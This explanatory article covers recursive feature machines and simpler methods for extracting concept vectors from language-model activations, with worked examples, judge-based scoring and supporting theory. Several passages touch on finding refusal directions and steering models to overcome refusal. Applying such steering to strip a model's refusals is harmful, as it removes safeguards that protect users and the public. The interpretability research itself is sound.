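# Gradient outer product methods for finding and steering concepts in language models

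## Concepts as directions in a language model's activations

Gradient outer product methods find how a neural network represents a concept. In a language model, they analyze the activations, which are the numbers the model computes while processing text, and return a direction in activation space for a concept such as refusal, a boastful mood or the fear of marriage. Researchers use the direction to detect the concept in new text or to steer the model's output toward it. The best-known of these methods is the recursive feature machine (RFM), which Adityanarayanan Radhakrishnan, Daniel Beaglehole, Parthe Pandit and Mikhail Belkin introduced in 2024. Simpler techniques also find such directions, one of them with a single subtraction, and it is an open question how much better the more complex methods work. The RFM's inventors ran most of the experiments that favour it, which matters when weighing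 the evidence.

### Tokens, layers and activations

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. The lists then pass through a stack of identically structured transformer blocks, called layers here. Each layer updates every token's list, and the updated list is the token's activation at that layer. Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta that appears in much of the RFM work, has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in each activation, so a 50-token prompt produces 1,600 activations. The model converts the final token's activation at the last layer into a score for every possible next token, picks one, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

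*Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning* (Davarmanesh, Wilson and Radhakrishnan, 2026) gives the equations of a block, which contains an attention step and then a small network that works on each token separately. The attention step mixes into a token's activation a weighted sum of the activations of earlier tokens. By the middle layers, the final token's activation can therefore carry information about the whole prompt, so most methods collect only one activation per prompt and layer, usually at the last or next-to-last token. Both steps add their result to the activation they receive instead of replacing it, so a vector added after layer 10 is still present after layer 11, together with whatever layer 11 computed in response to it.

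One can treat the 4,096 numbers as the coordinates of a point. The linear representation hypothesis holds that concepts correspond to fixed directions in this space, so the more of a concept a text contains, the further its activation lies along that concept's direction. Hsu, Beaglehole and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models*, trace the idea to 2013 work on word vectors, in which the difference between two words' vectors captured regular relations between the words. It is still a hypothesis. Training does not require a language model to represent concepts this way, and Davarmanesh and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows why such directions emerge or why a few hundred prompts are enough to find them.

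### Reading a direction and writing to it

A concept vector is a direction of length one in the activations of a single layer; papers also call it a steering vector. There are two things to do with it. Reading means computing the projection of an activation on the vector, that is, multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the products. A high projection suggests that the concept is present, and a detector compares it with a threshold. Writing means steering:

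new activation = old activation + strength × concept vector

A positive strength pushes the model toward the concept, a negative one away from it.

Suppose an activation has only three numbers, h = (2, 1, 5), and the concept vector is v = (0.6, 0.8, 0), which has length one because 0.36 + 0.64 = 1. The projection of h on v is 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 + 5 × 0 = 2. Steering with strength 3 adds 3v to h, which gives (2 + 1.8, 1 + 2.4, 5) = (3.8, 3.4, 5), and the projection becomes 3.8 × 0.6 + 3.4 × 0.8 = 5. The projection on v always rises by exactly the steering strength, because a vector of length one has a projection of 1 on itself. Projections on directions at right angles to v stay the same, so the projection on (0.8, −0.6, 0) is 1 both before and after steering. Projections on all other directions change. If an unrelated concept had the vector (1, 0, 0), for example, its projection would rise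 from 2 to 3.8. Concept vectors in real models can overlap in the same way, which is one source of side effects.

Subtraction shifts every token's activation by the same amount, whatever its starting projection. In this example, strength −2 brings the projection to zero, but it would take a projection of 0.5 to −1.5. Hsu and colleagues say this is why steering is too weak on some prompts and too strong on others.

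In practice, researchers compute a separate concept vector for each layer and add it at every token, often at nearly all layers at once. They usually use the same strength for every layer, because choosing each one separately would create too many combinations to test. Strengths can't be compared directly between models, because activations differ in size and a vector of length one can be a large change in one model and a small change in another. Davarmanesh and colleagues describe values between −1 and 1 as typical. In one experiment, Hsu and colleagues searched that range for Meta's Llama models but searched from −4 to 4 for one of Alibaba's Qwen models.

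A direction that detects a concept in a model's activations may not steer the model toward that concept. English and Mandarin text, for example, differ in so many ways that a large number of directions separate them, and there is no obvious reason why adding any one of these to the activations should make a model answer an English question in Mandarin. Detection relies on a correlation in the activations, while steering intervenes on the model, so a direction that works for one still has to be tested for the other.

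### Getting a direction from labelled prompts

The standard methods all begin with two kinds of prompts. To find a vector for the fear of marriage, Davarmanesh and colleagues ask the model for its thoughts on general statements such as "Money can't buy happiness". Half the prompts have a prefix telling the model to personify someone who is afraid of marriage. They use 400 statements per concept and record one activation per prompt at each layer, labeled 1 if the prompt has the prefix and 0 if it does not. Labels can also mark a prompt's topic. The MIT News article *Exposing biases, moods, personalities, and abstract concepts hidden in large language models* describes a vector for "conspiracy theorist" found using 100 prompts about conspiracies and 100 about other things.

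A weakness of the prefix design is that the prefix changes more than the concept. It also makes the prompt longer and adds an order to play a role. Because the label records only whether the prefix is present, any of these differences will separate the two sets. Davarmanesh and colleagues themselves warn that activations can differ because of a token's position in the text rather than the concept.

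Write h for the activation of a prompt and y for its label. The difference of means is the subtraction mentioned at the start:

v = (average h over prompts with y = 1) − (average h over prompts with y = 0)

The researcher scales the result to length one. There is nothing to fit and nothing to tune.

Principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction along which a set of points varies most, needs matched pairs: the same prompt with and without the concept. For each pair i, let δᵢ be the activation with the concept minus the activation without it, and let sᵢ be a random sign, +1 or −1. The concept vector is

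v = the vector u of length one that makes Σᵢ (u · sᵢδᵢ)² as large as possible

The random signs keep PCA from removing the average difference, which is the direction being sought. PCA normally subtracts the average of the points first, but flipping half of the differences makes their average roughly zero, so the subtraction has little effect. The method finds whatever varies most between the members of a pair, which may not be the concept. It also cannot distinguish v from −v, so the labels are needed afterwards to choose the sign.

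A linear probe is a regression from activations to labels. In its least-squares form it chooses weights w and a constant b that minimise

Σᵢ (yᵢ − w · hᵢ − b)² + λ‖w‖²

and the concept vector is w divided by its length. The penalty λ on large weights is indispensable, since with 4,096 weights and a few hundred prompts there are infinitely many perfect fits. A logistic probe instead predicts a probability, pᵢ = 1 / (1 + exp(−w · hᵢ − b)), and minimises

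−Σᵢ [yᵢ log pᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) log(1 − pᵢ)]

usually with a similar penalty. Its scaled weight vector stands at right angles to the boundary between the two classes. Hsu and colleagues add a convention that makes methods comparable: scale every vector to length one, and orient it so that its projections correlate positively with the labels. Least-squares regression has one further advantage, that it accepts graded labels such as a review's star rating, whereas the difference of means and PCA as defined here need a yes or a no.

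These methods can disagree even on clean data. Suppose a concept raises two of the coordinates by 1 each, but the second coordinate also varies more from prompt to prompt for unrelated reasons, with a variance of 4 against 1 for the first. The difference of means weights the two equally and gives (0.71, 0.71). A linear probe with plenty of data gives (0.97, 0.24), because the second coordinate is less reliable evidence about the label. The probe's direction is the right one for detecting the concept, but the better choice for steering is less clear, because the concept raised both coordinates by the same amount and only the difference of means reproduces that shift.

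An RFM uses the same labelled activations as the linear probes but fits a nonlinear predictor to them. The concept vector is the direction along which that predictor is most sensitive to changes in the activations.

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) find directions without labels. Researchers train an SAE, which is a neural network, on a very large number of activations to approximate each one as a short sum, h ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … . The d's come from a dictionary of many thousands of directions, and the f's are non-negative and almost all zero for any single activation. Training balances the accuracy of the approximation against the number of directions in use. Each d is a candidate concept vector, which researchers name after training by looking at the texts on which its f is large. Radhakrishnan, whose own method competes with SAEs, compared this in an interview with MIT News to "going fishing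 with a big net" and then sorting through the catch for the one species you wanted. The comparison is fair when researchers already know which concept they want, but an SAE can also find concepts that nobody thought to label. Training an SAE takes a lot of compute, but it happens only once per model and layer.

### How researchers score steered text

Detection can be scored by comparing predicted labels with true ones, but steering produces free text, so scoring it requires a judgment about whether the text shows the concept. Much of the RFM work uses a benchmark of 512 concepts, with roughly 100 in each of five classes: fears (of marriage, of buttons), lovers of particular places (Boston, Kuala Lumpur), personas (Ada Lovelace), experts (a medievalist) and moods (detachedly amused). The main result reported is the share of concepts toward which a method successfully steers the model. Testing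 512 concepts with several methods, strengths and questions produces too many answers for human scoring to be practical, so a second language model, called the judge model, scores each steered answer according to instructions.

Hsu and colleagues describe the usual procedure for choosing a steering strength, using 11 tasks of their own. For each candidate strength, the steered model answers a handful of prompts, and GPT-5 mini, a small OpenAI model, scores the answers. Tasks with one correct answer are scored by exact match instead. They keep the strength with the best average score. The steered model then answers 50 new prompts per task, and each answer is scored from 0 to 1. On Llama-3.1-8B, the search for a strength took an average of 3,910 seconds per task (a little over an hour), nearly all of it because the model has to generate text before it can be scored.

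A judge model can miss problems that its instructions don't mention. If they ask only whether an answer expresses a fear of marriage, an answer that does so while ignoring the question may pass. Hsu and colleagues built a test that exposes such damage from steering without a judge. The model had to return a document in two edited versions plus an exact copy, all in JSON, a strict format that programs can parse. An oversteered model can corrupt the copy or break the format well before its text turns to nonsense, and a program can detect both failures. The researchers also steered models toward one task and measured them on the others. Scores on general instruction-following barely moved, while scores on narrower tasks could fall much more, so a single broad quality check would have missed most of the harm.

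The same judge often picks the steering strength and scores the final outputs, so a quirk in its scoring can help a method twice. Small samples also add noise. With 50 prompts and a true success rate of 75%, the standard error on a single task is about six percentage points. Percentages from different papers are not comparable, because the papers use different judges with different instructions. Comparisons of methods within one paper are safer, because a judge that is too lenient is normally too lenient to all of them. The exception is a judge that favours the kind of text one method produces, which only human spot checks or automatic tests will reveal.

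### The main papers

The RFM predates its use on language models. Radhakrishnan, Beaglehole, Pandit and Belkin published it in *Science* in 2024, in a paper about learning in general. They argued that neural networks identify the relevant features of their input through the average gradient outer product (AGOP), and that one can compute the AGOP directly and use it in a much simpler predictor. *Exact Dynamics and Finite-Sample Trajectory Recovery of Linear Recursive Feature Machines* (2026) lists tabular data and faster optimisation among the RFM's later applications.

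In February 2025 Beaglehole, Radhakrishnan, Enric Boix-Adserà and Belkin posted a preprint that trained RFMs on the activations of language models to detect and steer concepts. The expanded paper, *Toward universal steering and monitoring of AI models*, appeared in *Science* on 19 February 2026. UC San Diego's own account, *A New Method to Steer AI Output Uncovers Vulnerabilities and Potential Improvements* (2026), mentions tests on open models such as Llama and DeepSeek, and reports that finding and steering a concept takes under a minute on one A100 graphics processor with fewer than 500 training examples. That is much less compute than fine-tuning a model or training an SAE requires, but not less than a difference of means, which needs no fitting. The team could not test closed commercial models such as Claude because outsiders cannot access their activations.

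Two follow-up preprints came out in 2026. Davarmanesh and colleagues changed which tokens, labels and layers the procedure uses, and Hsu and colleagues replaced the fixed steering strength with one computed from each activation. Radhakrishnan co-wrote both, and Beaglehole and Belkin co-wrote the second.

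## How a recursive feature machine extracts a concept vector

An RFM computes a concept vector for one layer from that layer's labelled activations. It fits a nonlinear predictor of the label, measures which directions in activation space change the prediction most, gives those directions more weight, and fits the predictor again. After a few rounds, the direction to which the predictor is most sensitive becomes the concept vector. Each layer needs its own independent run, so a model with 32 layers needs 32 runs.

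### Prompts and activations

*Aggregate and conquer* (Beaglehole, Boix-Adserà and colleagues, 2025), a February preprint from the RFM's inventors, sets out the full procedure. To separate Isaac Newton from Cam Newton, an American football player, it uses a different design from the prefix one described above. It takes sentences from the two men's Wikipedia articles, labels them 1 for Isaac and 0 for Cam, and puts the same question before each one, asking whether the following fact is about Isaac Newton. Unlike prefixed and unprefixed prompts, the two sets therefore have the same instructions, but they still differ in vocabulary, since one is full of physics and the other of football.

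For a "JavaScript" vector, each prompt contained a Python program followed by the first half of a rewrite. The label was 1 if the rewrite was in JavaScript and 0 if it was in Python. Unlike PCA, the RFM does not need matched pairs. The team reports that real text sometimes gave better vectors than synthetic text.

The researcher runs the language model once on each prompt and stores the last token's activation at every layer. Later experiments show that the choice of token matters a lot. With 400 prompts and Llama-3.1-8B, each layer yields a table of 400 rows and 4,096 columns, with one label per row.

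### Fitting the predictor

The predictor is a kernel ridge regression. It predicts the label of an activation x by comparing x with every training activation xᵢ:

f(x) = Σᵢ αᵢ K(x, xᵢ)

K is the kernel, a function that measures how similar two activations are, and αᵢ is the weight on training prompt i. The RFM uses a Laplace kernel with a matrix M inside it:

K_M(x, z) = exp(−√((x − z)ᵀM(x − z)) / L)

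When M is the identity matrix, the square root is the ordinary distance between x and z. Similarity is then 1 for identical activations and decays exponentially with distance, at a rate that depends on the bandwidth L. Other matrices change how distance is measured. For example, M = diag(4, 0) doubles differences in the first coordinate and removes differences in the second. A standard kernel regression keeps M fixed, whereas an RFM learns it from the data.

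The weights come from solving one set of linear equations:

α = (K + λI)⁻¹y

Here K is the n × n table of similarities among the n training activations, y is the list of labels, and λ is the penalty that keeps the weights small. With 400 prompts there are 400 equations in 400 unknowns, regardless of how many numbers each activation contains. Beaglehole and colleagues leave out a constant term in this and the other methods they compare because including one made the resulting vectors worse at steering.

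### From the predictor to a direction

The next step asks how the prediction changes when the activation moves. The gradient ∇f(x) is the list of the predictor's partial derivatives with respect to each coordinate of x. (Neural network training uses gradients with respect to the weights, which are a different thing.) Differentiating the kernel gives a closed form:

∇f(x) = −(1/L) Σᵢ αᵢ K_M(x, xᵢ) M(x − xᵢ) / ‖x − xᵢ‖_M

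where ‖u‖_M is short for √(uᵀMu). When M is the identity, each term is an arrow on the line between x and a training activation. The arrow points toward xᵢ if αᵢ is positive and away from it if αᵢ is negative, and it is longer when xᵢ is close. At a training activation, the term that compares the point with itself is zero divided by zero, because the Laplace kernel has a sharp peak there. Leaving that term out is reasonable, since the peak falls away equally in every direction.

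The average gradient outer product (AGOP) combines the gradients at all the training activations:

M_new = (1/n) Σᵢ ∇f(xᵢ) ∇f(xᵢ)ᵀ

Each outer product is a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix of the products of every pair of gradient coordinates. After averaging, the diagonal contains the predictor's mean squared sensitivity to each coordinate. For any direction v of length one, vᵀM_new v equals the average of (v · ∇f)². The top eigenvector of M_new is the v that maximizes this average, so it is the direction along which the prediction changes fastest in the mean-square sense. Beaglehole and colleagues call this "supervised PCA". Unlike ordinary PCA, it uses the labels.

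A recursive feature machine averages the outer products of the gradients instead of the gradients themselves, which can cancel. If a concept is present at both ends of an axis and absent in the middle, the gradients on the two sides point in opposite directions and average to about zero, but their outer products add up.

### Four points by hand

Take four activations with two coordinates each. The points (1, 1) and (1, −1) have label +1, and (−1, 1) and (−1, −1) have label −1, so the label depends only on the first coordinate. Let M be the identity, L = 2 and λ = 0.

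Each point has two neighbours at distance 2, with similarity e⁻¹ = 0.3679, and one diagonally opposite point at distance 2.828, with similarity e^(−1.414) = 0.2431. By symmetry, all four weights have the same size α, and each has the sign of its point's label. At (1, 1) the equation is α(1 + 0.3679 − 0.3679 − 0.2431) = 1, so α = 1.321.

The gradient at (1, 1) is the sum of three vectors, one from each of the other points. All three share the factor α/L = 0.661, so we can multiply by it at the end.

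- The point (1, −1) has a positive weight, so its arrow points toward it: 0.3679 × (0, −1) = (0, −0.3679).
- The point (−1, 1) has a negative weight, so its arrow points away from it: 0.3679 × (1, 0) = (0.3679, 0).
- The point (−1, −1) also has a negative weight, and its arrow runs along the diagonal: 0.2431 × (0.7071, 0.7071) = (0.1719, 0.1719).

The sum is (0.5398, −0.1960). At the other three points the first component is also 0.5398 and the second is 0.1960 or −0.1960, with two of each sign over the four points. The products of the two components therefore cancel in the average, and the squares give

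M_new ∝ diag(0.291, 0.038)

Multiplying by 0.661² gives the actual matrix, diag(0.127, 0.017). After one pass, the first coordinate has 7.6 times as much weight as the second, and the top eigenvector is (1, 0), the concept's axis.

The second entry is not zero, even though the label does not depend on the second coordinate. The predictor is a sum of bumps centred on four points, and it slopes a little in that direction because moving from (1, 1) toward (1, −1) brings the activation closer to another positive example. A second pass, with diag(0.127, 0.017) inside the kernel and L still at 2, raises the ratio of the first entry to the second from 7.6 to about 33.

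The difference of means on the same data, (1, 0) − (−1, 0) = (2, 0), has the same direction and takes one subtraction. The example shows how the AGOP works but is not evidence that the RFM finds better directions.

### Repeating the fit and fixing the sign

The new matrix replaces M in the kernel, and the researcher solves for the weights again. Distances stretch along the directions the last predictor was sensitive to and shrink along the others, so variation unrelated to the label affects the next predictor less. This is equivalent to multiplying every activation by the square root of M and then using an ordinary Laplace kernel.

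Beaglehole and colleagues run eight iterations per layer, and their pseudocode returns the final matrix. Later versions select the best predictor instead. *xRFM* (Beaglehole, Radhakrishnan and colleagues, 2025), an adaptation for tabular data, runs at most about 10 iterations and selects the predictor by its performance on held-out data. Hsu and colleagues choose the number of iterations by grid search and take the eigenvector from the best predictor.

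To choose the bandwidth L and the penalty λ, the 2025 preprint sets aside 20% of the training prompts, up to 256, and tests every combination of six values of L from 0.2 to 1,000 and five values of λ from 0.001 to 10. This takes 30 complete RFM runs per layer, or 960 for a 32-layer model.

In all these versions, validation measures how well the predictor detects the concept on held-out prompts, not how well the vector steers. Detection accuracy is a weak guide when detection is easy, because many settings can reach nearly the same accuracy and still give different vectors. Winninger (2026) encountered this problem with refusal. *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP* reports that linear classifiers often separate harmful from harmless prompts with over 99% accuracy when all the prompts are in English. Winninger built a dataset in four languages partly to make the task harder.

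As with PCA, the top eigenvector v of the chosen matrix gives the concept's axis but not which end represents the concept, because ∇f∇fᵀ is the same for a gradient and its negative. The researcher flips v if the projections of the training activations on it correlate negatively with the labels. In the four-point example, the projections on (1, 0) are 1, 1, −1 and −1, which match the labels perfectly, so (1, 0) stays as it is. The sign matters only for steering. If both ends of the axis represent the concept, the correlation is close to zero and the chosen sign is close to arbitrary.

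### The starting matrix

Beaglehole and colleagues start from the identity matrix, which treats every direction equally. Winninger found that the algorithm could be unstable with this starting point, mostly when the early iterations failed to find the main direction.

If an RFM starts from the matrix M₀ = wwᵀ, where w is the weight vector of a trained linear probe, it can only return the probe's own direction. This matrix has rank one, so only one direction counts toward distance. In the formula for the gradient, M multiplies every term, so ∇f(x) = Mu for some vector u. If M = wwᵀ, then ∇f(x) = w(w · u), which is a multiple of w for every x. The AGOP is then a multiple of wwᵀ, and the same holds in every later round. The general definition of an RFM in *K-Inverse-RFM* (2026) excludes this case by requiring a positive-definite starting matrix, which gives some weight to every direction.

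Winninger adds a second term instead:

M₀ = βwwᵀ + (1 − β)Σ₁₀

where Σ₁₀ is the covariance matrix of the activations, cut down to its ten leading directions, and β sets the mix. He also stops replacing M outright at each iteration and averages the new AGOP with the old matrix:

M_{t+1} = (1 − γ)M_t + γ · AGOP

One noisy iteration can then no longer erase what earlier ones found. The evidence for this recipe is limited. Winninger compared starting matrices on only four layers of one model, Alibaba's Qwen 3 8B, and does not claim that the choice is optimal.

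The new starting matrix also limits which directions the algorithm can find. Every gradient is M times a vector, so the rank of M can never grow. Winninger's M₀ has rank at most 11, so every direction the algorithm later returns is a combination of the probe's direction and the ten leading covariance directions. If part of a concept lies outside that space, more iterations will not find it. Starting from the identity matrix is far less restrictive. The gradients in the first round are then combinations of differences between training activations, so 400 prompts confine the search to at most 399 of the 4,096 dimensions.

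Some versions of the algorithm also raise the AGOP to a power before reusing it. The xRFM paper gives 1/4 and 1/2 as typical powers. Because xRFM multiplies the data by the resulting matrix directly, a power of 1/2 matches the update described above, and 1/4 has a weaker effect. In the four-point example, a power of 1/4 would pass a ratio of 2.8 to the second round instead of 7.6. *DANCE* (Feng, Reich and colleagues, including Beaglehole, 2026) applies RFMs to image embeddings and makes the kernel itself more flexible by raising the scaled distance to a tunable power.

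### Prompts, settings, cost and software

Beaglehole and colleagues report using as few as 64 labelled prompts per concept. Hsu and colleagues used 200 for most tasks and 50 for one about overcoming refusal. Davarmanesh and colleagues used 400 per concept, and Winninger trained on 500 pairs of harmful and harmless prompts.

The bandwidth matters most when the kernel is badly out of scale with the data. On the four points above, with L = 0.2, the smallest value in the preprint's grid, the first coordinate gets only 1.05 times the weight of the second after one pass. The similarity between neighbours is 0.00005, the diagonal point has almost no influence, and the two neighbours contribute arrows of equal length, one along each axis. With L = 1,000, the largest value, the ratio is 34. Winninger warns that the method is sensitive to its few settings, which take some care to tune on language model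 activations. He often ended up with six iterations, L = 30 and λ = 0.001, but a bandwidth of 30 suits only activations of a similar size, so it may not suit other models.

Extracting a concept vector with a recursive feature machine takes little computation. For 1,000 activations of 5,000 numbers each, Winninger estimates about 5 × 10⁹ operations to build the kernel matrix and reports a total runtime on the order of seconds on a laptop with an RTX 4090 graphics processor. His figures suggest that a full eigendecomposition would take more computation than the kernel matrix, though he describes the kernel matrix as the dominant step. Fully decomposing a 5,000 × 5,000 matrix takes on the order of 10¹¹ operations, about 25 times as many. A researcher who needs only the top eigenvector can use a faster iterative method. With either method, the total is far below the roughly 10¹⁸ operations that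 Winninger estimates for refusal cone optimisation, which finds several refusal directions by gradient descent through the language model and takes hours on the same laptop. The difference of means takes only about five million additions.

For steering, the fitting time rarely matters much, because the search for a steering strength takes far longer, and a fixed-strength vector from any method needs that search. All the methods also need enough memory to run the language model. Beaglehole and colleagues used a single A40 or A100 GPU for models with 8 or 9 billion parameters, and two to three nodes of Nvidia's larger GH200 system for Llama-3.3-70B.

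The inventors have released two code packages. The first, neural_controllers, accompanies the language model work and has a simple interface for finding concept vectors, detecting concepts and steering. The second, xRFM, is a general prediction tool for tables of data that follows the conventions of scikit-learn, a widely used Python library. It splits large datasets into groups of up to 60,000 rows and trains a separate RFM on each, so a few hundred prompts would all fit in one group. It can also keep only the diagonal of the AGOP, which suits tables because each column has its own meaning. This would work poorly for concept vectors, because each eigenvector of a diagonal matrix lies along a single coordinate (unless some of the diagonal entries are equal), so every concept would be reduced to one number in the activation.

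### Labels that are numbers

The labels need not be 0 and 1, since kernel ridge regression accepts any numbers as y. The gradient, the AGOP and the sign rule work as before. To find a vector for sentiment, Beaglehole and colleagues asked the model to rate Amazon appliance reviews out of 5 and used each customer's star rating as the label. The resulting vector moved the model's own reviews up and down the scale.

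Least-squares probes can also be trained on such ratings. A difference of means requires two groups, so the researcher would have to compare, say, four- and five-star reviews with one- and two-star ones, which drops the three-star reviews and ignores the difference between four stars and five. Davarmanesh and colleagues use graded labels differently, replacing the label of 1 on each prefixed prompt with a measure of how strongly the model attended to the prefix.

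If the predictor has no constant term, shifting every label by the same amount changes the result. With labels of 1 and 0 instead of +1 and −1 in the four-point example, one pass gives the first coordinate 4.1 times the weight of the second instead of 7.6 times. The predictor falls to zero far from the data but must average 0.5 over the four points, which adds a slope toward the centre at each of them. Ratings from 1 to 5 have a larger offset relative to their spread. Subtracting the average rating from every label before fitting removes this offset.

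## What theory says about the direction it finds

On the four points in the previous section, an RFM, the difference of means and a linear probe all give the same direction. Their directions differ when the noise within each class is correlated, or when a concept has no single average direction. Two examples small enough to solve exactly show these situations, and two theoretical papers from 2026 prove conditions under which the AGOP finds the right directions in larger problems. The RFM's inventors raised the separate question of whether the right directions for prediction are also right for steering.

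### When the noise is correlated

Suppose an activation has two coordinates. Activations with the concept follow a Gaussian distribution with its centre at (1, 0), and equally many activations without it follow one with its centre at (−1, 0). Both classes have the covariance matrix

Σ = [[1, 0.8], [0.8, 1]]

so each coordinate has variance 1, and within a class a high value of one usually comes with a high value of the other. The difference of means, scaled to length one, is (1, 0).

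The second coordinate has the same average in both classes, so it can't predict the label on its own, but it helps reveal noise in the first. When the second is high, the first is probably too high as well, and subtracting 0.8 times the second corrects for that. The corrected score x₁ − 0.8x₂ has the same class averages as x₁, but its standard deviation is 0.6 instead of 1, so a detector that uses it is right 95% of the time instead of 84%.

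No classifier does better on this data. For two equally common Gaussian classes with the same covariance and with averages that mirror each other, the log-odds of the concept are w · x, with

w = Σ⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀) = (5.56, −4.44)

where μ₁ and μ₀ are the averages with and without the concept. At length one this is (0.78, −0.62), about 39 degrees away from the difference of means.

A linear probe with plenty of data finds this direction, and so does the AGOP. The ideal predictor is p(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−w · x)), and its gradient is p(1 − p)w. The gradient gets shorter farther from the boundary between the classes, but it always lies along w. Every outer product is therefore a multiple of wwᵀ, and the top eigenvector of their average is the probe's direction. A nonlinear predictor has no advantage here, and one fitted to a finite sample can only approximate the direction that the probe finds directly.

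### When the concept lies at both ends

Suppose the activations follow a standard normal distribution in any number of coordinates, and the concept is present whenever x₁ and x₂ have the same sign. Flipping the sign of every coordinate leaves the label unchanged, so both classes have a mean of exactly zero. The difference of means is therefore zero, and the best linear probe has zero weights. On a finite sample, both methods still return a unit vector after scaling, but its direction is due to chance.

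The label jumps at the axes and has no useful gradient, so we use the smooth function f = x₁x₂ as the predictor. Its gradient is (x₂, x₁, 0, …, 0). Since x₁² and x₂² average 1 and x₁x₂ averages 0, the AGOP has ones in the first two diagonal entries and zeros everywhere else. It identifies the x₁–x₂ plane and discards every other coordinate, which neither simpler method can do.

The two nonzero eigenvalues are equal, so every direction in the plane is a top eigenvector, and sampling noise determines which one an RFM returns. Small steps along any of them have little effect on the concept, because adding s·v to every activation changes x₁x₂ by only s²v₁v₂ on average. At strength 0.1 along (0.71, 0.71), the share of activations with the concept rises from 50% to 50.2%. At strength 3 it rises to 97%. Strength −3 works equally well, because both shifts move nearly all the points into a quadrant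 where x₁ and x₂ have the same sign. Strength 3 lowers the share to 3% along (0.71, −0.71) and leaves it at 50% along (1, 0).

One matrix for the whole dataset can also mix up directions that matter for different inputs. In their paper on tabular data, Beaglehole and colleagues construct a function that depends on coordinates 1, 3 and 5 when x₀ is positive and on coordinates 9, 11 and 13 otherwise. A single RFM identifies all seven coordinates as relevant but doesn't separate the two cases, which is why xRFM splits the data first. If a language model represented a concept one way in questions and another way in stories, an RFM trained on both would have the same problem.

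### The central subspace theorem

In the example with two signs, the label depends on the activation only through two directions. Statisticians call such a relation a multi-index model:

y = h(Ux) + noise

Suppose the true function has the form h(Ux), where U has r rows and r is much smaller than the number of coordinates d. The rows of U span the central subspace. The function can change only along these rows, so its average gradient outer product (AGOP) would normally reveal the subspace exactly. In practice we have only a fitted predictor, which may be poor. In May 2026, Zhu, Davis and colleagues proved in *Average Gradient Outer Product in kernel regression provably recovers the central subspace* that a poor predictor can still be good enough to recover the central subspace.

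The theorem concerns samples of size n = d^(p+δ), where p is a whole number and δ is between 0 and 1. With that many samples, kernel ridge regression learns the target's terms up to degree p and almost nothing of the rest. If those terms involve every direction in the central subspace, the angle between that subspace and the span of the top r eigenvectors of the fitted predictor's AGOP shrinks to zero as d grows. Accurate prediction takes many more samples, on the order of d raised to the full degree of the target.

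One of Zhu and colleagues' test functions depends on a single direction z and has the formula z + (z⁴ − 6z² + 3)/√24. The linear term is enough to reveal the direction, so by the theorem's scaling, finding it when d = 100 takes somewhat more than 100 examples. Predicting the quartic term takes on the order of 100 million. The two terms contribute equally to the variance, so a predictor that has learned only the linear term misses half of the signal, even though its AGOP already points the right way. In their simulations with d = 100, the angle to the true subspace became small while the test error was still large, and further RFM iterations reduced both. They also tested a target whose lowest-degree term is z₁z₂, as in the example with two signs. For that target p is 2, so by the same scaling more than 10,000 examples are needed.

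The proof makes strong assumptions. The coordinates of the input are independent and equally likely to be +1 or −1, h is a polynomial of fixed degree, r stays fixed as d grows, and the kernel is a smooth function of the inner product of two inputs. The central subspace must also be spread over many coordinates, a condition known as weak coherence. The team's simulations with Gaussian inputs, with a Laplace kernel and with a subspace concentrated on a few coordinates suggest that recovery holds under broader conditions than the proof covers. The theorem also covers only the first fit. The team proved that one update of M stretches the relevant directions and leaves the others at their original scale, but how much this improves the second fit is still a conjecture.

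### Linear recursive feature machines

More is known about the later rounds when the predictor is linear. A linear predictor Fx has the same gradient everywhere, so its AGOP is FᵀF. A linear RFM fits a ridge regression to reweighted inputs Bx, computes the overall weights F on the original inputs x, sets B = (FᵀF + εI)^(1/4) and repeats. The small number ε keeps B from scaling any direction to zero.

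In October 2026, *Exact Dynamics and Finite-Sample Trajectory Recovery of Linear Recursive Feature Machines*, which Radhakrishnan wrote with three co-authors, characterised this procedure from start to finish. On any fixed dataset, F converges to the unique matrix that minimises

(1/2n)‖FX − Y‖² + λ tr((FᵀF + εI)^(1/2))

where X and Y hold the inputs and the outputs. The second term is a smoothed sum of the singular values of F. It favours predictors that use few directions, which helps when there are many outputs to predict at once.

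A yes-or-no concept has only one output, so F is a single row wᵀ and already uses only one direction. The condition for the minimum then simplifies to

(XXᵀ/n + λ′I)w = Xy/n, with λ′ = λ/√(‖w‖² + ε)

This is the equation for ridge regression with a different penalty. A linear RFM run to convergence on a single concept therefore produces a linear probe. If a kernel RFM finds better concept vectors than a well-tuned probe, the improvement must come from the nonlinear predictor or from how the procedure sets its penalty and stopping point.

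The October results also describe the path to that endpoint when the input coordinates are uncorrelated and have equal variance. With unlimited data, the first update finds the relevant subspace exactly. Later rounds only change the weights on directions within it, and the error eventually shrinks by a constant factor per round. With n examples, where n exceeds some multiple of d, the algorithm stays within order √(d/n) of this ideal path at every round, even though every round reuses the same data. When the inputs are correlated, the directions can rotate from round to round and these guarantees no longer apply. They therefore don't cover the first Gaussian example. An experiment on predicting words in web text, with 20,000 coordinates and about a billion examples, showed roughly the same 1/√n decay on correlated data.

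### How far activations fit the assumptions

Concept vectors come from far smaller samples than the theory assumes. For Llama-3.1-8B, with d = 4,096, 400 prompts are about d^0.72. In the theorem of Zhu and colleagues this corresponds to p = 0, where the predictor learns only a constant, whose gradient is zero. By the same scaling, a linear concept would need more than 4,096 prompts, and the example with two signs would need more than 16 million. The factor √(d/n) from the linear analysis is 3.2, which is too large for the bound to be useful.

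The inputs and the kernel don't match either. Activations are continuous and correlated, and the Laplace kernel's sharp peak breaks the theorem's smoothness condition.

The method can still work on activations. If most of their variation lies along a few hundred directions, the d that matters is much smaller than 4,096. Prompts with different labels also often differ so strongly that a small sample is enough to separate them. These are plausible reasons why 64 or 400 prompts work in practice, but nobody has proved a theorem based on them. The multi-index model is a reasonable guess about concepts, since the linear representation hypothesis is its r = 1 case. The theory therefore makes the AGOP a sensible choice, but it guarantees nothing about a vector extracted from a particular layer.

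### Separating two classes and moving between them

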